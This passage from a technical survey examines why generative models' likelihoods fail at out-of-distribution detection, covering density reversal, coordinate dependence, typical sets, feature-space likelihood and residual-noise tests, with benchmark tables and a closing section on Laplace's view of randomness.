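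Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that very different networks rank the CIFAR-10 test images similarly by density, with plain images at the top and cluttered ones at the bottom. If limited data were the main source of error, different models would probably make different mistakes. They then trained new models on a single cluttered image, the one with the lowest density in the training set. The rank correlation between the new and old rankings was 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, which predicts images piece by piece, and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

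A single cluttered photograph gives a model no reason to prefer plain ones, so the preference must come from the network and its training. This supports the estimation-error account, but also suggests that more photographs would not remove the error. The result does not hold for every architecture. When trained on the single photograph, PixelCNN++ had a correlation of only 0.13 and favoured images that resembled that photograph.

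### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be unreliable even if the model were perfect. Whether an event is anomalous should not depend on how someone records it. Given unlimited data, then, a detector should reach the same verdict after any reversible change of units or coordinates. Density does not meet this requirement. If *z* is a reversible function of *x*, then

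*p*_Z(z) = *p*_X(x) / |dz/dx|,

so the density falls where the new coordinate spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose a monitor measures the gap *x* between requests to a server in seconds, and the true density is e⁻ˣ. A gap of 0.1 seconds has density 0.905 and a gap of 2 seconds has density 0.135, so the longer gap looks more unusual. Another monitor records the same gaps as rates, *z* = 1/*x* requests per second. The density of *z* is e⁻ˣ divided by |dz/dx| = 1/*x*², which is *x*²e⁻ˣ. The 0.1-second gap now has density 0.009 and the 2-second gap has density 0.541, so the shorter gap looks more unusual.

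If each monitor flags the 5% of gaps with the lowest density, the one that uses seconds flags pauses longer than 3 seconds, while the one that uses rates flags almost only gaps shorter than about 0.05 seconds. Both use the exact density, but only the second would flag a burst of rapid requests.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. If a density is positive everywhere on a region without holes or dents, a reversible change to just one coordinate can put the points in almost any order of density. A change of coordinates can also make the density uniform, as *z* = 1 − e⁻ˣ does for the gaps above, so that every point gets the same score, as with the access tokens. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting data to a familiar distribution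 such as a bell curve therefore does not solve the problem.

They also construct an image in which the ordinary colour values are misleading. Most pixels are shades of black, spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the region for white. Only about one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white pixels are packed so closely in that space that their density equals that of the black ones. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, while a density cut-off would flag a particular dark grey.

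Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one, so points outside the support stay outside. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest bell-curve noise to the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. But a positive density can still be extremely small. If photographs and house numbers are well separated, a perfect model of slightly noisy photographs would still give house numbers a far lower density in ordinary pixel values. The theorem shows that density is not guaranteed to detect anomalies, but it does not show that pixel values are the kind of coordinates that cause the reversal.

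Changing coordinates alters densities but not the probabilities of discrete items. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values and still shows the reversal, so coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

Text is discrete too, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that how a program divides it into units is similarly arbitrary. For example, a monitor could replace every 32-digit access token with one placeholder symbol before computing surprisal. The 128 bits would shrink to almost nothing, but the monitor could no longer distinguish the string of zeros from a legitimate token.

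The likelihood ratio between two sources does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. However, it requires a guess about the outside source. Thresholding the density also involves a guess. Järve and colleagues argue for thresholding by assuming that outside data are uniform, but data that are uniform in seconds are not uniform in requests per second. Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing which anomalies to look for. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector does better than chance against every possible outside source, so some choice is unavoidable.

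### High density with almost no probability

The probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with extremely high density can still be improbable if it is so thin that its volume is tiny. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model trained on photographs places images of house numbers in such regions, which would explain why it assigns them high density but never generates them.

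Their illustration is a three-dimensional model with two clusters. The normal cluster is a thin sheet that extends a distance σ in two directions and a much smaller distance ε in the third. The outside cluster is a thread that extends σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model gives the thread a small total probability δ. The density at the centre of a cluster is proportional to its probability divided by its volume, so the thread's central density divided by the sheet's is

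[δ/(σε²)] / [(1 − δ)/(σ²ε)] ≈ δσ/ε.

With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴, the centre of the thread is 100 times as dense as the centre of the sheet, yet only one generated point in 10,000 comes from the thread. If the normal data formed the thread and the outside data the sheet, the ratio of outside to normal density would be about δε/σ, or 10⁻¹⁰. This matches the asymmetry in the experiments, where simple outside images get higher densities than complex normal ones, but complex outside images do not get higher densities than simple normal ones.

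Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the data. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by making small changes to the list of numbers that represents an image and counting the independent directions in which the image itself changes by more than a threshold. They choose the threshold so that the counts for training images agree with a standard estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours. For diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, they use a different estimator.

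Their detector has two cut-offs. Like Bishop's rule, it flags an item whose log-likelihood is low, but it also flags an item whose log-likelihood is high if its local intrinsic dimension is low. The table gives the AUROC with likelihood alone and with both cut-offs.

| Training data / outside data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: both | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
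| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement on digits and house numbers is large, but the detector is still weak on celebrity faces. The figures are also somewhat optimistic. Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC from the best pair of cut-offs at each false positive rate, and finding that pair requires examples of the outside data, whereas a real monitor would have to fix both cut-offs in advance. Under their scoring, two cut-offs can never do worse than one, because setting the dimension cut-off to zero gives the likelihood test again.

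Like Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues assume that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, but they do not accept poor fit as the cause. They found that a flow trained on pictures of clothes gives its own generated pictures lower likelihoods than it gives handwritten digits. The flow's density is by definition the true density of the pictures it generates, so estimation error cannot explain this result.

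This is good evidence that density can mislead even when it is exactly right. It is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues, who object that the flow gives digits any density at all, because a comparison with the flow's own pictures starts from that mistake. The two accounts are fairly compatible if the geometry describes where the error lies and why it goes unnoticed. Kamkari and colleagues use Kirichenko and colleagues' work on neighbouring pixels to explain why the dense regions contain house numbers.

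Lu and colleagues report an experiment that fits the geometric account. They added faint noise to pictures of house numbers, which raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of photographs. But Glow now assigned the noisy house numbers a lower likelihood than photographs, which the variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues does not predict. If house numbers lie on a very thin surface, even faint noise would push them off it and sharply lower their density. The result does not favour the geometric account over the entropy account, because noise also raises the entropy of the pictures.

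### Likelihood on learned features

If pixel values are poor coordinates, the same rule may work better in others. Most recent work follows Kirichenko and colleagues in replacing the pixels with features from an encoder, a neural network trained on other images. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and found that it still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs. Likelihood was a much better detector when they trained a diffusion model on features from a classifier.

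Their main test used ImageNet as the normal data and four other image collections as outside data. They compared the likelihood with a simpler score, the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images. The table shows the mean AUROC for five of the encoders.

| Encoder | Likelihood of features | Distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained on labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
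| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, an earlier version | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d, trained on labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing parts of images | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Switching encoders changes the result by up to 0.31, compared with at most 0.07 for switching detectors. With the MAE encoder, the reversal returned for one collection, iNaturalist, where the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414. The distance score was also below 0.5 there, which suggests that the problem lies in the features rather than in likelihood. The encoder mattered just as much in a medical test, with healthy tissue as the normal data and tumours as the outside data. The AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

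*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) shows that the choice of encoder also determines which anomalies a monitor can catch. Bhuyan used the same method with all three encoders and took CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data.

| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
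| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is designed to keep its features the same when an image is damaged. This is useful for recognising objects, but a monitor built on these features would be little better than chance at detecting a faulty camera.

These results favour the coordinates explanation. Diffusion models fail on pixels and succeed on good features, and changing the features has more effect than changing the detector. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern across 59 combinations of encoder and task, in both images and text. They compared a detector that fits a single bell curve to all the features with one that measures the slope and curvature of the density around each point. The better detector depended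 on the data set when encoders were weaker, but with the strongest encoders both did well and the difference was negligible. With features from DINOv3, the slope-and-curvature detector separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943, whereas Järve and colleagues reached 0.731 on the same pair using likelihoods of features from a much smaller network.

Estimation error still matters once the features are fixed. Järve and colleagues' diffusion model separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. With 200 classes of ImageNet as the normal data, it scored only 0.522 at separating them from similar images, while a simple bell curve fitted to the same features scored 0.709. The features evidently contained information that the diffusion model did not capture.

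Bhuyan's results contain a cleaner example. Each density model had two versions, one trained on the raw features and one on features rescaled to a common spread. Rescaling divides every density by the same constant, so it cannot change the ranking by true density. Yet for ResNet-50 it raised the AUROC on damaged photographs from 0.926 to 0.981, so the two versions must have differed in how well they estimated the density.

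A better fit to normal data does not always improve detection. Ding and colleagues found that it did with DINOv2 features: the models that assigned the fewest bits per dimension to new normal images were also the best detectors. Li and colleagues found the opposite with ResNet-50 features. They fitted one bell curve to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the fitted shapes with spheres. The fit got worse, but detection improved at every step. Both findings may be correct, since the studies used different features and density models, but an engineer cannot judge a monitor by its fit to normal data alone.

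Features don't cleanly test the coordinates explanation either, because Le Lan and Dinh's theorem concerns reversible changes and an encoder discards information. Discarding pixel detail probably makes the density easier to estimate, so some of the improvement may come from smaller estimation errors. It can also remove the information needed to detect an anomaly. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far their features lay from those of the three known classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier had never been trained to tell dogs from cats.

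Larger encoders discard less of the relevant information, but they also bring in knowledge from outside the normal data. Ding and colleagues' best encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more classes than the normal data and probably includes many of the kinds of object that counted as anomalies. Its success shows that likelihood can work with well-chosen features, but not that a model can recognise the unfamiliar from normal data alone.

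Since no encoder catches everything, Bhuyan combines several. Bhuyan converts each encoder's log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of normal images that score at least as low, and the monitor raises an alarm if the smallest p-value falls below a cut-off. At a given cut-off, this catches at least as many anomalies as the best single encoder, but it also raises more false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 5% of normal images, together they flag about 14%. To bring the total back to 5%, each cut-off must drop to about 1.7%. Bhuyan accounts for this by setting the final cut-off on held-out normal images. The combined detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three kinds of outside data in the table and on a fourth, pictures of textures.

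## Typical sets and tests of typicality

A flat grey frame has a far higher density under a model of photographs than an ordinary photograph does, yet a working camera almost never records one. A typicality test uses only the likelihood and flags any item whose surprisal is far from the entropy in either direction, so it can flag an image for being too likely. Kamkari and colleagues detected such images by combining the likelihood with a second score, the local intrinsic dimension.

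### The typical set

The typical set of a source consists of the outcomes whose surprisal is close to the entropy. For a sequence of *n* independent draws, the condition is

|(1/n) log₂(1/*p*(x₁, …, xₙ)) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy of one draw and ε is a chosen tolerance. The left side is the excess surprisal per draw, ignoring its sign.

A coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits per toss. With ε = 0.1, the typical sequences of 100 tosses are those with 69 to 81 heads. They make up fewer than one in 10,000 of all possible sequences, but their total probability is about 87%. For 1,000 tosses and the same ε, the typical set's probability is more than 99.99%. This probability approaches 1 as sequences get longer because their average surprisal per draw converges to the entropy. This convergence is called the asymptotic equipartition property.

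If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence is not in the typical set. Its surprisal is 41.5 bits, about 40 bits below the entropy. It is roughly 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but there are about 2.4 × 10²³ of those sequences, and together they have a probability of 9%.

Bell curves in many dimensions behave the same way. Take 3,072 independent normal values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is 0. But each squared value averages 1, so the squared distance from that point averages 3,072, and the distance is about √3072 ≈ 55 standard deviations. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. As the distance *r* grows, the density falls but the volume available at that distance grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹,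 and their product is greatest near 55.

The excess surprisal of a point at distance *r* from the mean is (r² − 3072)/(2 ln 2) bits. It is zero at a distance of 55.4 and −2,216 bits at the mean. The surprisals of samples have a standard deviation of 57 bits, so the surprisal at the mean, the densest point, is 39 standard deviations below average.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a bell curve centred on an all-grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks grey. They conjecture that images of house numbers have a similar position in Glow's distribution, which would explain why Glow, when trained on photographs, gives them a high density but never generates one.

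The analogy is imperfect because the equipartition property concerns long sequences of independent draws, and the pixels of a photograph are not independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that comparable guarantees exist only for special families of distributions. Suppose a security camera films an empty corridor half the time, with a surprisal of 1,000 bits per frame, and a crowd the other half, with a surprisal of 9,000 bits. The average is 5,000 bits, but every normal frame is 4,000 bits away from it. A faulty frame with a surprisal of 5,000 bits would therefore look more typical than any normal one.

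### A test for batches

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a test that decides whether a batch of M items came from the normal source. The preparation takes three steps:

1. Compute the model's average surprisal on its training data and use this as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw M items at random, with replacement, from normal data that the model did not train on. Record the absolute gap between their average surprisal and the estimate. Repeat this 50 times. (Resampling of this kind is called the bootstrap.)
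3. Set the cut-off so that 99% of the recorded gaps fall below it.

In use, the monitor computes the same gap for each new batch and flags the batch if the gap exceeds the cut-off.

The theory seems to call for estimating a model's entropy from data the model generates, since entropy is the average surprisal of that data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this usually worked worse than using training data. With a Glow model trained on images of clothes, it flagged no batches of 10 or 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces. The version that used training data flagged 69% of the batches of 10 and all the batches of 25. The researchers attributed the difference to the wider spread of likelihoods among the model's own images. The test used in practice therefore checks whether new data has the same average surprisal as the training data, which is not quite the same as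 checking whether it belongs to the model's typical set.

The table gives the share of outside batches that the test flagged. The test also flagged between 0% and 5% of normal batches. For the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 1% of them.

| Model and training data | Outside data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
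| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, clothes | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothes | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothes | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothes | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test handles the reversed cases where the one-sided rule fails. Its worst result is on NotMNIST with PixelCNN, which gives letters and clothes almost identical likelihoods. The variational autoencoder separates the same two sets nearly perfectly, so success depends on the model as well as the data. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave the two CIFAR sets similar likelihoods to faces. The gap for the CIFAR sets was even smaller than for new faces, so no cut-off could have worked.

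With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at a batch size of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues had argued that, with large enough batches, the test detects any outside source unless that source's typical set lies inside the model's. They attribute the CIFAR-100 result to this exception because, they say, CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the exception would require CIFAR-100 to lie inside CIFAR-10. The result shows only that the two datasets have nearly the same average surprisal under this model.

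The entropy identity shows when this happens. If the model *p* is accurate, the gap for a large batch from an outside source *q* approaches

|KL(*q*, *p*) + H(*q*) − H(*p*)|.

The gap between an outside source's average surprisal and the model's entropy vanishes when the source's KL divergence from the model exactly offsets its lower entropy. Suppose the model describes a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and someone replaces the coin with a machine that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails. The machine's entropy is zero, and its KL divergence is 0.81 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy. A hundred tosses from the machine therefore have a surprisal of 81.1 bits, exactly the expected surprisal under the model. Testing a larger batch of these sequences would not change this.

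### Why one item is harder than ten

Averaging surprisal over a batch reduces chance variation without changing the average difference between the sources. Under Glow, house numbers average about 3,300 bits less surprisal than photographs. Suppose the surprisals in each set follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000 bits. To flag 1% of single photographs, the monitor needs a cut-off about 5,150 bits from the photographs' mean, and only 18% of single house numbers fall beyond it. For batches of two, the standard deviation of the average drops to 1,414 bits and the cut-off to 3,640, so the monitor catches 40% of house-number batches. For batches of ten, the cut-off is 1,630 bits and the monitor catches more than 99%. The experiment's results were close to these, at 42% for batches of two and 100% for batches of ten.

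Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a general bound. Let *p* now be the normal source, *q* the model, and *s* the number of items in a batch. The chance that a normal batch falls outside the tolerance ε is at most

[KL(*p*, *q*)² + Var(log *q*)/s] / ε².

A larger batch shrinks the variance term, which allows a tighter tolerance, but it doesn't reduce the KL term, the error that comes from an inaccurate model.

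Many monitors must check each prompt or command before the system acts on it, so they cannot use a test that needs a batch. Neighbouring items may also come from unrelated users. Morningstar and colleagues object that the batch test assumes the items in a batch are either all normal or all anomalous. In the example above, one house number among nine photographs moves the average by 330 bits, far less than the cut-off of 1,630.

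The same problem occurs within a single image, because a small defect contributes little to a total over thousands of pixels. *LACToS* (2026) therefore tests the typicality of small regions instead of whole images.

### Objections to the typical set

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the reversal to estimation error, question why the typical set should define what is normal. The small size and high probability that its defenders cite are not unique to it. For the 75% coin, replacing a typical sequence, such as 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with slightly higher total probability. The typical set differs from such alternatives in that its members are close to equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why anomaly detection should require that.

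A sequence of 100 heads is still worth flagging after the swap, because a coin with two heads would produce it every time. This reason comes from a guess about what might have gone wrong, as in the likelihood ratio, and not from the size or probability of a set. The sequence that Zhang and colleagues remove is typical, but it is just as suspicious, since a coin that changed partway through would explain it well.

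They also construct different sources that no likelihood score can tell apart. The normal source is a two-dimensional bell curve, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. One outside source reflects some of the points drawn from this curve so that the two coordinates always have the same sign. Another moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Both look quite different from the original, but the densities of their points under the normal source follow exactly the same distribution as the original's. The typicality score is calculated from the density, so it also does no better than guessing.

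The construction is even simpler for discrete data. If several outcomes are equally probable, an outside source can concentrate their combined probability on any of them without changing the distribution of surprisals. For example, all 2¹²⁸ possible values of the 32-digit access token have a surprisal of 128 bits, so they all belong to the typical set, including the string of zeros. The typicality test therefore cannot flag the zeros, although it does flag a flat grey image under a model of photographs. Testing strings in batches does not help, because a thousand strings of zeros still have an average excess surprisal of zero.

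Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof extends this construction to any score. Suppose a detector assigns each item a number, and at least some numbers apply to more than one item. The proof has three steps:

1. Group the normal source's outcomes by their score.
2. Within some groups, move probability from some items to others, keeping each group's total the same. The result is a different source.
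3. Since every score is as common under the new source as under the old one, any rule based on the score flags both sources equally often.

The true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every cut-off, so the AUROC is 0.5, even if the detector uses the normal source's exact distribution. For example, a monitor could score tokens by the longest run of a repeated digit, which would catch the zeros. It would miss a faulty generator whose tokens always began with "a" but had the usual mix of run lengths.

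Detectors can still be useful under the theorem, but a detector's success against some outside sources does not show how well it will do against others. The theorem also applies only to decisions about single items. A monitor that kept a thousand tokens and compared their first digits would soon detect the "a".

### What the defenders answer

Defenders of typicality mainly appeal to empirical results. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges the criticism but notes that a typicality score based on the slope of the log-likelihood performs very well on several benchmarks. This success does not settle whether the criticism is right, because Zhang and colleagues predict it too. If a model wrongly gives out-of-distribution images too much density, their surprisals will be unusually far below the average for training images, and a two-sided test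 will flag them whatever the cause.

Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate bell curve to CIFAR-10 pixels, and its likelihoods distinguished photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.02, even worse than deep models. They infer that the reversal may come from high-dimensional probability rather than a defect in deep networks. But a bell curve is a very poor model of photographs, so estimation error could also explain this result.

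Their other experiment used a source whose density they could estimate independently of the models being tested. They treated a trained variational autoencoder as the true source and made outside images by setting half of its code values to zero, which moves the code towards the dense centre of its distribution. These images had higher likelihoods under the source than its normal images did. Outside data can therefore have a high density even under the true source, but it remains unknown whether house numbers do under the true source of photographs.

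Estimation error also affects typicality tests. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) compared models with a source whose density was known. Almost all samples from the source lay in each model's typical set, but only about 40% of each model's samples lay in the source's typical set. A monitor that used one of these models would accept many items that the source almost never produces. Li and colleagues also conclude that typicality has problems very similar to those of density.

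### Testing for leftover structure

A monitor can detect the machine that repeats heads, heads, heads, tails by its pattern, even though its surprisal is exactly right. To look for such patterns, the monitor can remove everything the model can predict and check whether the remainder looks like noise.

Wang and colleagues do this with a white-noise test. A model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The test subtracts the prediction and rescales the remainder, called the residual. For normal images, the residuals should be white noise, meaning that they have mean 0 and variance 1 and that no residual is correlated with any other. The test then computes the Box–Pierce statistic,

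Q = d (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²),

where *d* is the number of residuals and ρ_l is the estimated correlation between residuals *l* places apart. For independent residuals Q averages about *L*, while any real correlation adds an amount that grows with *d*. With 3,072 residuals, a correlation of only 0.1 at a single distance adds about 31. For images, Wang and colleagues count only correlations between pixels in the same column, because most other distances add noise to the score.

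They give an example of a sequence that passes a typicality test but fails this one. The sequence repeats a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its average square is 1, as expected for a sample from a standard bell curve, so it lies at the typical distance from the centre. But every value equals the one two places earlier, so ρ₂ is large.

The same statistic can catch the string of zeros. If the monitor treats the 16 possible hexadecimal digits as the numbers 0 to 15, subtracts the mean of those numbers and divides by their standard deviation, every zero becomes −1.63. With L = 1, the string scores Q ≈ 224, while random tokens average about 1. The statistic misses the first 32 hexadecimal digits of π after the point, which score only 0.08 even though a short program can produce them. Testing for compressibility covers such cases in principle.

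On images, the white-noise test usually did better than the two-sided likelihood test on single items. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers was 0.16 for the likelihood, 0.69 for the two-sided test and 0.83 for the white-noise test. With a simple linear predictor in place of the network, the figures were 0.02, 0.76 and 0.95. But on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the deep-network version of the white-noise test scored only 0.62 against house numbers, while the two-sided test scored 0.93.

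A linear predictor cannot recognise objects, so its success suggests that these benchmarks mostly measure differences in texture. Wang and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it, since the two sets have similar textures. The white-noise test's score fell to 0.60 with the linear predictor and 0.58 with the deep network. Using the residuals from a variational autoencoder's reconstructions raised the score to as much as 0.84.

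### Combining several statistics

Differences can also cancel out in the total surprisal. Under a flow, the log-likelihood is the log-density of the converted list plus the volume term. If one of these is 1,000 bits too low for an image and the other is 1,000 bits too high, the image's excess surprisal is zero. Morningstar and colleagues' method, Density of States Estimation, therefore checks each part separately. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value, such as an energy.

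For a flow, the method records the log-likelihood and its two parts for each normal image, then fits a smooth curve to each of these three statistics to show how common each value is. To score a new image, it finds the height of each curve at the image's value and adds the logs of the three heights. A low sum marks the image as anomalous. Unlike a distance from the average, this score can also handle the security camera example, because the fitted curve would have one peak at 1,000 bits and another at 9,000.

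The detector in *The Signal in the Noise*, which runs images backwards through a flow and tests the result for noise, also combines statistics. A CIFAR-10 image becomes 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so a single image supplies enough data for a statistical test, without a batch. The method calculates two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the numbers and compares the share below each value with the share that a bell curve predicts. It detects a wrong average, spread or shape.
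- The power-spectrum statistic breaks the list into waves of different frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their powers by the mean. For white noise the ratio is 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and pushes the ratio up.

The detector ranks each statistic against its values on normal images and uses the higher rank as the score. Setting the cut-off on normal images controls the false positive rate even if the flow is inaccurate, although the detector will then miss more anomalies. The table compares the detector's AUROC on single images with that of the other scores, all computed from the same flows.

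| Training data / outside data | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

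Testing for typicality corrects the worst failures of testing for low likelihood, but it does slightly worse where likelihood already works, because it also flags normal images that are unusually likely. On CIFAR-10, the images it rated most anomalous were ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds. Likelihoods vary so widely within CIFAR-10 that it contained both the most and the least likely images in the comparison with house numbers. The likelihoods of celebrity faces fall in a narrower range within that of CIFAR-10, so on average the faces look more typical than CIFAR-10 images do.

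The same paper tested damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaged over 19 kinds of damage, the AUROC was 0.59 for likelihood, 0.69 for typicality, 0.78 for Density of States Estimation and 0.85 for the new method. The ranking depended on the type of damage. For images with added Gaussian noise, which is unexpected randomness, the three likelihood-based scores reached 1.00 and the new method 0.91. For JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, likelihood scored 0.45, typicality 0.44 and the new method 0.97. A monitor might reasonably run both kinds of test.

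The impossibility result still applies to these statistics. If a camera freezes on one ordinary photograph whose numbers look like the expected noise, every frame passes the test, and only comparing frames would reveal the fault.

Bomatter and Gouk, who co-wrote that paper, have since applied these scores to recordings of brain activity in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026). They simulated faults such as swapped electrodes, a wrong sampling rate and excessive filtering. Scores from generative models detected the altered recordings considerably better than scores based on a diagnostic classifier's outputs, which largely missed them. Both kinds of score helped to predict when the diagnosis would be wrong, since some errors come from difficult recordings that are not out-of-distribution.

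### Slope and curvature

A typicality test normally needs a likelihood and an estimate of the entropy. *SCOPED* (2025), by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, replaces them with the slope and curvature of the log-density, which a diffusion model can estimate more cheaply. Let s(x) be the slope of log *p* at *x*, as a vector, and let κ(x) be the sum of its downward curvatures in all directions. For data from *p*, the average of ‖s(x)‖² equals the average of κ(x), which suggests the score

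T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x).

For the bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the slope at *x* is −x and κ is 3,072 everywhere, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/3072. This is 1 at the typical distance of 55.4 and 0 at the mean, where the density is flat. Real data may not have T = 1, so the detector learns which values of T are common among normal items and flags items with rare values.

Barkley and colleagues later computed the score on DINOv3 features instead of pixels. The table gives their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, alongside figures they took from earlier work.

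| Detector | House numbers | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Density of states | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 |
| Slope and curvature, pixels | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |
| Slope and curvature, DINOv3 features | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| Single bell curve, DINOv3 features | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.970 |

The 0.995 for Density of States Estimation on CelebA is far above the 0.432 in the previous table. The underlying models differ, but image size may also matter. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when researchers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging blurs an image, and blur is easy to detect. In their own tests, Barkley and colleagues first shrank all images to the same size, so blur from enlargement cannot explain their results with DINOv3.

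The slope-and-curvature score does no better than guessing against CIFAR-100 when it is computed on pixels. It does very well on features, but so does a single bell curve, which only measures an item's distance from the average.

The bell-curve detector never flags an item for being too close to the centre. Its success suggests that outside images rarely end up there once the features are good, and Barkley and colleagues found that these images moved away from the centre as the encoder improved. The problem that typicality tests address may therefore be less common in features than in pixels. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies typicality to embeddings of prompts.

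The slope-and-curvature score T is undefined for the access token because every possible string is equally probable. The log-probability therefore has zero slope and curvature, so T is zero divided by zero.

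## When a single object counts as random

A typicality test cannot distinguish thirty-two zeros from any other access token, because all the tokens are equally probable. The zeros still look suspicious, and long before computers existed, philosophers were asking whether such suspicion is justified.

### Laplace's letters

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace argues that every sequence of twenty coin tosses has the same probability, and that regular sequences turn up less often only because there are fewer of them. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some philosophers, that twenty heads in a row is "less easy in its nature" than an irregular mixture. A regular sequence suggests a cause because a cause would explain it better than chance does.

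Laplace gives the example of letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". These fourteen letters have about 3.6 billion distinguishable orders, all equally likely by chance. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that a person had arranged them, and one in two that such a person would spell the word. The odds that a person did it are then about 1.8 million to 1. Laplace adds that if no language contained the word, the same arrangement would not suggest any particular cause, even though it would be just as improbable.

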